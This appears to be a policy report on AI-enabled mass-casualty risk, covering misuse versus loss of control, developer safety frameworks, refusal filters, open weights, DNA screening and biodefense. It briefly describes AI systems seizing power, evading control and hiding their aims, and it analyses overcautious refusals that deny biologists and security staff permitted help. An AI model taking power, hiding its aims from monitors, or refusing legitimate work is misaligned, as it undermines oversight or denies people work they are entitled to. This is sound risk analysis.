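An AI system might also gain power without killing anybody, and this risk does not depend on whether a lone person could cause mass death. People could give the system authority over companies, armies or public services because it does the work well, and later find that they cannot take that authority back. Chin treats such a gradual loss of control as a separate risk from a sudden one. A system could also accumulate money, break into computers or win over human supporters.

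An AI takeover is easier if mass destruction takes few resources, but it may still be possible if destruction takes many. In an invented example, the chance of a takeover is 2 per cent in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second, so making destruction harder would remove only a quarter of the risk. Someone convinced that lone actors will never kill 100,000 people therefore has reason to worry a little less about loss of control, but not to dismiss it.

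The danger from lone actors also does not depend on hostile AI. A perfectly obedient system would be more useful to an attacker than one with its own plans, unless its developer had also trained it to refuse harmful requests.

### Which danger researchers rank higher

Judging by surveys and interviews, AI specialists worry somewhat more about misuse than about loss of control, at least over the next few years. The 272 specialists in the survey put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 9 per cent for AI systems with the wrong aims, assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. Without those precautions, the figures were 21 and about 17 per cent. Twenty-seven per cent of the specialists named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, more than named any other risk.

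The order of the risks is more informative than the numbers. The specialists' definition of a catastrophe includes purely financial losses, and each specialist rated only the risks they had expertise in, so different people judged different risks. The forecasters and biosecurity experts put the chance of a human-caused outbreak at about 0.3 per cent a year, which implies roughly 1.5 per cent over five years, less than a tenth of the 21 per cent. The survey's notes mention tournament forecasts of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but those are for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people.

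Heads of AI companies give a similar answer in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its reporters ask AI leaders which risk worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with senior figures from Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived biological weapons. But companies may find it easier to admit that bad users are a danger than that the product itself is.

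The main reason to rank misuse above loss of control is that it needs fewer new developments. People who want to kill already exist, whereas loss of control requires an AI system with both harmful aims and the ability to act on them. The main reason for the opposite ranking is that loss of control might do more damage and be harder to stop, because a capable system could adapt to whatever people did against it.

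The ranking may therefore depend on the scale of the harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the median estimate at a 2008 Oxford conference was a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. A much later forecasting tournament, cited in the survey of 272 specialists, put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. The groups and dates differ too much for a close comparison, and the second figure covers every way AI might cause extinction. But it is easier to see how an attacker could kill 100,000 people than how one could kill everybody.

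Biosecurity specialists disagree more about which humans pose the greatest risk. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2022) that the most significant new risks come largely from insiders, groups backed by hostile states, and people who experiment irresponsibly. CNAS thinks policymakers have underrated the risk from the routine work of well-meaning scientists. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue for looking beyond lone terrorists because a test for one kind of weapon provides little information about another, and because companies lack the classified information to judge who the likely attackers are.

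AI could change the abilities of lone actors most, since states already have experts. But, as with experts and novices, a small gain for a more capable group can add more risk than a large gain for a less capable one. There are stronger grounds for considering states the most dangerous source today, because they have the worst record.

Some protections work against several sources of risk. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* recommends safeguards at many steps along the path to biological harm, so that they apply whether or not AI is involved. Others protect against only one source, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. That training does not prevent laboratory accidents, and it cannot be relied on if the model itself has hostile aims. The table compares the sources on the points that matter for prevention.

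| Source | Number of actors | Intent | Warning time | Main uncertainty | Where a safeguard can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Possibly millions, very few of them willing | Deliberate | Often short, since nobody else need know | How many would try, and how much AI helps them | AI systems, suppliers, police, public health |
| Trained insider | Thousands | Deliberate | Some, if colleagues notice a change | Whether a motive develops after vetting | Employers and workplaces, public health |
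| Laboratory accident | The laboratories that do risky research | None | Days or weeks, if staff notice and report it | How many infections go unnoticed | Choice of research, laboratory safety, public health |
| State | Fewer than 200, few of them with such weapons | Deliberate, or none if a weapons programme has an accident | Often years, because large programmes leave traces | What governments want and what they hide | Treaties, intelligence, deterrence, public health |
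| AI system acting on its own | Few models, possibly with millions of copies | The system's own aims, which nobody chose | Unknown, because it might hide them | Whether a system will have both the aim and the means | Training, testing, limits on access, monitoring, and physical barriers to weapons |
| Structural pressure | Whole industries or groups of states | None | Often years, but easy to ignore | How much it adds to the other risks | Laws and agreements that bind all competitors |

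## Safeguards in AI systems

AI companies can limit how much their models help people who want to kill. The leading companies take similar approaches, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. Each promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities during development and, if it finds any, to add safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release. The three early policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards fall short.

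### Whom the capability thresholds describe

These promises take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. In its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk", though a more direct one than the amount of computing used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act uses computing instead, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

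Capability is an indirect proxy for risk because it covers only how much a model could help an attacker. It leaves out how many people would attack, which is the largest uncertainty in Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic.

Most biological thresholds are defined by the skill of the person an AI could help. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* summarises OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 thresholds. Each company had a lower threshold for helping novices and a higher one for helping experts develop something new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) proposes wording for the whole industry, and METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a sample policy that developers can adapt. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out that company's own commitment.

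| Source | Person described | How much help counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, as summarised in *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* | Novices, such as people with an undergraduate science background | "Substantially assist" | OpenAI still uses the level names High and Critical; Anthropic's 2026 system cards use new names |
| Anthropic's 2026 system cards (CB-1) | Someone with a basic technical background | Meaningful help | In use |
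| Frontier Model Forum | People with "limited scientific expertise" | "Significantly enabling", compared with other available resources | Guidance that binds nobody |
| METR | A "nontechnical expert" | "Enable" | Sample text |
| Meta | Both low-skill and high-skill actors | "Substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Version 2, which replaced an older framework |

None of these wordings specifies a budget or a deadline, although it matters a great deal whether a novice has a weekend or a year, and $1,000 or $1 million. Righetti's proposed threshold does set a deadline of three months. The adverbs in these wordings are also vague. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, one reader could call that a doubling and another could call it negligible.

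Small changes in wording can decide which models cross a risk threshold. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised Meta's older framework for counting a model only if it had "all of" the capabilities that an attack required. In the earlier example of a project with six equally hard stages, a model that made five of them certain would raise the chance of success from 1.6 to 50 per cent. The old test would still classify that model as safe because it did not help with the sixth stage. "Substantially contribute" is a better standard for a danger that depends on a chain of steps.

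### When one company's standard depends on another's

The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two tiers. At a "critical" level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The lower "tracked" levels, new in this version, cover significant but less severe risks. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give its staff time to prepare.

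Google considers what other public models can do, among other factors, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That is sensible for a single release, since an attacker could use the other model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that standards could weaken collectively. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

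The same evaluation, by SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Google's and Meta's frameworks, and they measure only companies' written policies. A company with a vague policy may still be careful, but outsiders cannot hold it to specific commitments.

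California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Because vague promises are hard to violate, the law gives companies some reason to make fewer definite ones.

### From training data to the police

Developers can add safeguards at several stages, starting with the choice of training data. Leaving out hazardous material reduces the dangerous knowledge a model can provide. According to Casper (2025) in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, it also improves the model's resistance to tampering about tenfold. But the model becomes less useful to vaccine researchers who need that material, and the developer cannot restore the knowledge for trusted users without further training.

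Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal is immediate and uses few resources, but the model often has to judge a stranger's purpose from only a few lines of text. Most companies therefore add automated filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A company can update a filter in days, without retraining the model.

Companies use several layers of safeguards because filters can fail. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office found failures in four leading chatbots in November 2026. Three layers that each stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests would together stop 99.9 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but only 90 per cent if all three missed the same requests. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and nobody outside the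 companies can easily measure it.

Account monitoring covers a longer period than a filter does, which helps because a question that looks innocent alone may look suspicious after fifty others from the same person. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed five cases of dangerous biological research that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic considered the cases evidence that states of concern were doing significant research with both peaceful and military uses, not that an attack was imminent. The cases show that monitoring finds some worrying users, but they are weak evidence about lone novices, who may leave fewer traces or may be very rare.

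A company that finds a worrying user can close the account and also tell the police. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people have disagreed about when companies should tell the police. If companies reported every violent message, the police would have to sort through reports that were mostly about novelists, gamers and angry teenagers, but if companies waited for a definite plan, they would miss people who never typed one. Monitoring also means that companies keep and read private conversations, including those about users' health or marriages.

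### The cost of refusing biologists and security staff

Most people who ask about dangerous biology have good reasons. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who said that the information behind a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". No filter can perfectly separate the two uses when the requests are worded identically.

Because attackers are so rare, most of the people even an accurate filter stops will be innocent. In a hypothetical example, ten million people a year ask a model about biology, and ten of them intend mass murder. A strict filter stops all ten but wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the others, or about 100,000 people. A looser filter stops nine and wrongly refuses 0.1 per cent, or about 10,000 people.

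| | Attackers stopped | Other people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 10 | About 100,000 |
| Looser filter | 9 | About 10,000 |

Stopping the tenth attacker requires 90,000 more wrongful refusals. Suppose the model's help would raise that attacker's chance of killing a million people by one in 10,000, which is 100 expected deaths. Suppose also that one in 10,000 wrongful refusals delays a treatment enough to cause ten deaths. The additional refusals would then cause 90 deaths, making the two filters almost equally good. The looser filter would be clearly better if the attacker's added chance were one in 100,000, and the strict one would be if it were one in 1,000.

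Nobody knows how many people would die in attacks aided by AI systems, or how many would die because AI systems refused to answer questions that could have sped up a treatment. An attack would be front-page news for months and might put the developer out of business, while a treatment that arrived a year late would get no news coverage, and no patient could trace the delay to a refusal. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to refuse too much in biology, though they also lose customers if they do.

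Security staff have the same problem. Someone testing a hospital's network for weaknesses has to ask much the same questions as an intruder. Ransomware attacks increase deaths among hospital patients, so a filter that keeps defenders from finding a flaw first could itself lead to deaths. Attackers who already have other tools would lose less from the filter than defenders who follow the rules.

Verified access reduces this loss by letting people show who they are and why they need an answer. In the example above, if nine-tenths of the wrongly refused researchers could get access this way, the lives lost to the strict filter would fall from 90 to nine, making it clearly the better choice. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's conclusion that protecting such content will require "account and institutional signals" of a user's legitimacy. Yet *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*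 points out that the companies' thresholds, like the laws based on computing, set requirements for developers but include little about who may have the capability.

Any list of approved users will exclude some legitimate users and include some dangerous ones. A university or drug company can vouch for its staff, but a student, an amateur, or a scientist at a little-known institute in a poor country may have nobody to vouch for them. Verification works best against an untrained lone actor, who has no laboratory or employer, and much less well against a trained insider, whose credentials are real.

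### A restricted release and a filtered one

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release. In June, it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards in Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model.

With a restricted release, safety depends mostly on choosing the users well. The company knows who they are and can closely watch such a small group, so its filters do not have to be as good. Everyone else has to wait, including small firms and volunteers whose software also has flaws. For hacking, a wait of a few months gives defenders time to repair many of the flaws before attackers get a similar tool. The benefit is less clear in biology, because nobody can repair human bodies the way a company repairs software. The time would help only if governments used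 it to strengthen other defences.

A filtered release benefits nearly everyone, but its safety depends on whether the filter sorts requests correctly. Sending doubtful requests to a weaker model reduces the harm from mistakes. A biologist whom the filter wrongly flags still gets an answer, though a worse one, and may be able to continue the work. An attacker also gets the worse answer, but this protects people only if the weaker model is not itself dangerous. As models improve, a company has to keep checking that its weaker model is still weak enough to be safe.

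Both approaches require the developer to keep control of the model. With that control, the developer can remove a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model if new evidence shows that the risk is greater than it thought.

### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use it. Filters and account checks run on the developer's computers, so neither applies to somebody who runs a copy at home. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so the only lasting protection is to leave dangerous information out of the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the result of publishing weights as permanent and widely distributed access to advanced capabilities.

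In November 2025 Casper estimated that open-weight models were only "a few months behind" the best closed ones, and the lag is still a matter of months. If it is six months, restricting a closed model protects the public for about six months, unless developers of open-weight models also hold back. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in June 2026, so with a six-month lag an open-weight model could have them by about the end of the year. But the lag is an average over many abilities and could be longer in biology if developers leave the most dangerous material out of their training data.

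The main argument for limits is that a developer can't take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas waiting six months to publish a harmless one loses only six months of its benefits. *Beyond the Binary* therefore recommends a tiered system, in which developers publish models that meet concrete, testable safety criteria and hold back the rest. This would not restrict most open-weight models, which are far below a dangerous threshold.

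*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Meta argues that publishing a model lets outside researchers inspect it and assess its capabilities, which should improve risk evaluation in general. Open weights also let a hospital or a government run a model without sending its data to a foreign company, and they keep a few firms from deciding who may use a powerful technology. Even *Beyond the Binary* calls open-weight models a powerful driver of innovation.

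Opponents of limits also say that someone else will publish anyway. The strength of this argument depends on whom a limit would delay, which *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) addresses with a cost-benefit model. If one developer is a year ahead of all the others, it can delay a dangerous model by up to a year by holding back. If five developers are equally advanced and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and better judgement by one company does little to fix it. An agreement that bound all five would fix it, but they may be in countries that do not trust one another.

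So the case for limits is strongest for the first developer to reach a dangerous level and weakens as others reach it. The companies' own frameworks allow them to decide either way. Google's allows it to publish a model's weights even at a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Meta requires a model's risk report to be updated when the model moves from closed to open release, because it can then do more harm.

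### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Open-weight models also figure in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed or a disaster has happened, and work backwards to its causes. This one covers computer, biological and chemical attacks, and examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors (who pass models on to users) and governments could contribute to one.

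The division into three groups is useful because a safeguard can fail after the developer has finished its work. A developer can release a closed model before its safeguards are ready, or publish weights it should have kept private. A distributor can pass on a model that someone else has altered. Governments decide whether either has to meet any standard. Casper and colleagues conclude that the choices companies and governments are making now will largely determine what happens, according to *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), which includes an interview with Casper.

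The paper ends with nine predictions, presented as falsifiable, about how the first major attack may occur. Readers will be able to compare them with events, as Booker and colleagues did with the forecasts in Lugar's survey, but only after an attack, which could be many years away. A single attack would also be a small sample.

In the interview, Casper made two predictions. He thinks the harm will probably come through biology, chemistry or computers, where companies and government institutes are already looking. He also thinks a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The second prediction is fairly likely to be right, since it rules out only closed models with good safeguards, but it has an uncomfortable consequence for the most careful companies.

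If one company's safeguards stop 95 per cent of the would-be attackers who use its model, but one in five would-be attackers uses an equally capable model without safeguards, only 76 per cent are stopped overall. Improving the first company's safeguards from 95 to 99 per cent, at great expense and with many more wrongful refusals, would raise the total only to 79 per cent. Adding safeguards to the second model that stop 95 per cent of its would-be attackers would raise the total to 95 per cent.

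Casper and colleagues count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold used in the two American AI laws. An attack could therefore confirm all nine predictions without showing whether AI can help one person kill 100,000.

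## Safeguards outside AI systems

Safeguards outside AI systems work no matter which model an attacker uses, and most also work against people who use no AI at all.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, sorts defences by where they act. Limits on AI models are upstream, supplier checks are midstream, and detection and emergency response are downstream. GCSP's *Delay, Detect, Defend* groups them under the three headings in its title. Sorting them instead by the factor they reduce makes it easier to see how they combine.

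| Factor | Measures that reduce it | Do they help against accidents and natural epidemics? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Threat assessment, tips from family and colleagues, personnel checks, deterrence | Mostly not |
| Chance of success | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Mostly not |
| Harm per success | Early detection, protective equipment, clean air, vaccines, backup systems | Yes |

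Suppose these measures cut attempts by 20 per cent, the chance of success by 50 per cent and deaths per success by 60 per cent. Expected deaths would fall to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16 per cent of what they were. That is an 84 per cent reduction, compared with 60 per cent from the most effective group of measures alone. The reduction would be smaller if the people who get past one measure are also best able to get past the others.

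### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that biologists can design a DNA sequence on a computer and order it like any other laboratory supply. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If something looks wrong, the supplier can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the authorities.

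Screening was voluntary at first. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that leading companies formed a consortium in 2009 because governments had given them no specific guidance. Its members agreed to check sequences and customers, keep records and follow common guidelines for reporting suspicious orders.

In the United States, screening is becoming compulsory for part of the market. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Approved suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight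 years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The earlier American framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare their own compliance. Under the new one, a federal standards agency will test the screening systems and health officials will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

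Screening is still voluntary for purchases that involve no federal money. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* quotes the bill's sponsor, Tom Cotton, as saying that it will require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The House has a similar bill. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them, so NTI wants the next Congress to enact a combined version. Major American suppliers support a law for the whole market, as do the heads of major AI companies and the AI sceptics who backed an open letter reprinted by Heal Security.

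The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission describes national screening rules in the European Union as "divergent or absent". Its proposed Biotech Act would make screening and reporting compulsory for certain high-risk products and for DNA-making machines, and would set up an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the act as a proposal in April.

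American rules may matter abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

Screening affects only one part of a long project, but it can reduce the risk a lot. In the earlier example of a project with six stages, an AI adviser that raised the chance of success at each stage to 80 per cent gave the whole project a 26 per cent chance. If a separate barrier that the attacker could not avoid stopped three attempts in four, that chance would fall to 6.6 per cent. The barrier would remove three-quarters of the risk however good AI became at helping with everything else.

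The effectiveness of DNA screening depends on how many suppliers screen and how well they do it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get, and public information to be too vague to reveal which suppliers might make a mistake.

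Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, instead of anybody being allowed to own a machine that makes it. This would make checks simpler, but would also slow down laboratories that now make their own DNA and give the companies a lot of power over research.

### Noticing people before they attack

Threat assessment means judging whether somebody who has alarmed others is moving towards violence, and intervening if so. A team might include police officers, psychologists and staff from a school or workplace. It looks at what the person has said and done, such as making threats or preparing for an attack, because no profile of age, beliefs or illness reliably identifies attackers. The team can act long before there are grounds for an arrest, by arranging treatment, keeping in touch with the person or removing their access to weapons.

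This can work only if attackers give some sign beforehand, and many do. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, examined 119 people who carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told family or friends about their intention. In 82 per cent, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot.

However, people who notice warning signs often don't tell the police. James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun examined 63 attackers for the FBI in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (2018). Slightly more than half had revealed their intention to somebody. People who noticed worrying behaviour usually spoke to the future attacker about it, but someone told the police in only 41 per cent of cases. A friend may not want to get an innocent person into trouble, and most people who say alarming things are harmless.

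Reporting a suspected plot often helps to stop it. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) studied 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009 and found that observations by police officers or the public had exposed more than 80 per cent of the foiled ones. That figure covers only foiled plots. The share of all plots that somebody notices in time is unknown, because nobody can count the plots that people abandoned without telling anyone, and a successful intervention may leave no record of an attack that would have happened.

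Nearly all this evidence is about shootings and bombings. A project that could kill 100,000 people would probably take longer, giving others more time to notice it. If somebody has a 2 per cent chance each month of noticing and reporting a plot, the chance of a report is 4 per cent over two months and 38 per cent over two years. AI could therefore make plots harder to stop simply by making them faster.

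A careful loner may also give few warning signs. Ted Kaczynski lived alone, and the FBI caught him only after newspapers published his essay in 1995 and his brother recognised the ideas in it and reported him.

### Checks on insiders

Employers are in the best position to notice a problem with a trained insider. American rules require a federal background check on anyone who works with the most closely regulated pathogens. For the highest-risk of these, employers must also keep assessing whether staff remain suitable, which matters because a motive may develop years after hiring.

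Bruce Ivins had worked for the US Army for more than 20 years when the anthrax letters were sent. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his records after his death and concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from that work. The panel already knew that the FBI suspected him of sending the letters, so the warning signs looked clearer to its members than they would have to a manager at the time.

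Strict checks can also make people hide their problems. If scientists might lose their jobs for seeing a psychiatrist, some who need help won't ask for it, and their employer will know less than before. Colleagues are more likely to report a worry if the usual result is leave and treatment instead of dismissal.

### Stopping a small outbreak from becoming a large one

If prevention fails, the death toll depends largely on how soon anybody notices. In an outbreak where each case causes two more, the seventh round of infections has 128 new cases and the tenth has 1,024. Detecting the outbreak three rounds earlier therefore leaves health workers with an eighth as many new cases to find and isolate.

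Doctors usually notice an outbreak when several patients have the same unusual illness. Laboratories can sometimes find it sooner by testing sewage or by reading the genetic material in samples from patients. AI might speed up detection as well as attacks, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance and diagnosis.

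An overly sensitive detector can do harm, though. The US government's BioWatch programme put air monitors in cities to detect a biological attack, but natural microbes kept setting them off. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these false alarms undermined trust in the system. An official who has seen dozens of false alarms may well hesitate to respond to a real attack.

Protective equipment and clean indoor air reduce the number of people each patient infects. Suppose each case would otherwise cause two more on average, good masks cut transmission by 30 per cent, and better ventilation and filtration also cut it by 30 per cent. Either measure alone lowers the average to 1.4, which still lets the outbreak grow, but both together lower it to 0.98, so the outbreak eventually dies out.

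Even measures that only slow an outbreak give people more time to respond. If each patient infects two people, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with about six if each patient infects 1.2. *The Four Pillars* adds that protecting essential workers keeps critical industries running, so they can make more equipment and develop treatments. It estimates that its plan might make widespread protection in the first stages of a catastrophe possible by the end of 2027, for less than $1 billion.

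RAND researchers examined equipment and other physical measures for protecting civilians in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025). These measures can work before anybody has identified the disease. Clean air protects people from almost anything that spreads through the air, including colds, but not from diseases that spread in other ways.

Scientists have to identify a pathogen before they can develop a vaccine against it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year, and governments and companies have since adopted a goal of 100 days. In *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024), Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated that meeting this goal would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths. Their estimate comes from a model that assumes manufacturers could also have produced and distributed the doses early enough.

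### Backup systems for hospitals and utilities

Backup systems similarly limit the harm from computer attacks. A hospital that keeps separate copies of its records, practises working on paper and has agreements with nearby hospitals can go on treating patients while its computers are down. Water and power companies can keep manual controls and spare parts so that a failure lasts hours instead of weeks.

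Preparing hospitals for ransomware has modest known benefits because the known death tolls are modest. If better preparation had halved the deaths from ransomware at American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, it would have saved an estimated 21 to 34 Medicare patients. The same preparations, such as good backups, also help when computers fail by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals around the world cancelled operations.

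### Defences that do not depend on the cause

A virus spreads the same way whether it came from an attacker, a laboratory accident or an animal. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the American screening policy, Wang (2026) writes that the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the origin of the next pandemic. Biosecurity specialists like to say that "nature is the world's worst bioterrorist", but in an article reposted by UNDEF, an Argentine university, Steph Guerra of RAND suggests that AI may soon make this maxim outdated.

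Cleaner air also prevents ordinary disease, which makes spending on it much easier to justify. Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk varies a hundredfold depending on the attempt rate, which nobody knows. If the low end is right, screening aimed only at attackers is worth far less. But a clean-air programme that cost $1 billion and prevented 500 influenza deaths a year would be worth funding even if no lone actor ever attempted an attack. At the American government's figure of $8.75 million for each death prevented, the benefit would be about $4.4 billion a year.

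In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a broader argument of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want institutions to reform so that society can cope with the technology.

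Their proposal has a clear advantage over model safeguards because resilience does not require every developer in the world to cooperate. However, their point about slow organisations also applies to defences. One attacker can start using a new model in an afternoon, while clean indoor air requires the owners of thousands of buildings to spend money. The case for resilience is therefore a more convincing reason to start work on defences early than to worry less about what developers release.

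### Nine layers for different attackers

In August 2026 RAND published a report, with Guerra as lead author, that proposes nine layers of defence against biological attacks that use AI. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) lists the layers' four aims: controlling access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. The RAND report treats readiness for outbreaks as part of deterrence, because an attacker who expects a quick response has less to gain.

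So many layers are needed because different attackers can be stopped by different safeguards. RAND compared six types of attacker, from a person or small group with few resources to a state almost as advanced as the United States. The main result, summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), is that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred.

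A lone novice depends on strangers for nearly everything, including advice and supplies, and any of them can refuse. A state has its own scientists, laboratories and factories, so a private company's refusal hardly slows it down. But a state has more to lose than a lone actor, so other countries can deter it by threatening to retaliate. The threat is credible only if those countries can work out who attacked, and *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists better attribution of biological attacks among its priorities.

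The threat of punishment does little to deter somebody who expects to die in the attack. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) suggests that good public health might still deter such a person, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the same idea. But this works only on people who consider their chances of success. A person with delusions may not, and preparedness is then valuable mainly because it reduces the number of deaths.

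RAND also wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs. Suppose an AI company and a supplier each wrongly flag one customer in 1,000. If they share a million customers and their errors are unrelated, each would flag about 1,000 innocent people, but only about one of them would be on both lists. In practice, a scientist who studies a dangerous disease could easily be on both for the same innocent reason. Sharing the lists also gives more organisations sensitive information about innocent people.

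In planning the nine layers, RAND considered only attacks at least about ten times as large as the Covid-19 pandemic, and concentrated on preventing them. Several of the layers would be weaker if the United States acted alone. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest layers would take more than four years to build.

### Watching everybody

All of these measures would leave some risk, and the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns a technology so destructive that even a very small remaining risk would be too much. Bostrom describes a far more drastic remedy for that case, "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In his illustration, everyone has to wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year,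 the total would be less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

Such a system could work against any lone actor, whatever their motive or method. But in some scenarios it would have to be in place before anyone invented the dangerous technology, because the first attacks might come too soon afterwards to set it up in time. People would then have to accept constant surveillance without knowing whether the danger it guards against exists.

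If the software wrongly flagged one in a million of the world's 8 billion people each day, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a day and almost three million a year. Even if it also flagged ten real attackers that year, only about one alarm in 290,000 would be real. Officials would soon learn to expect false alarms, and millions of innocent people would have to explain themselves to the police.

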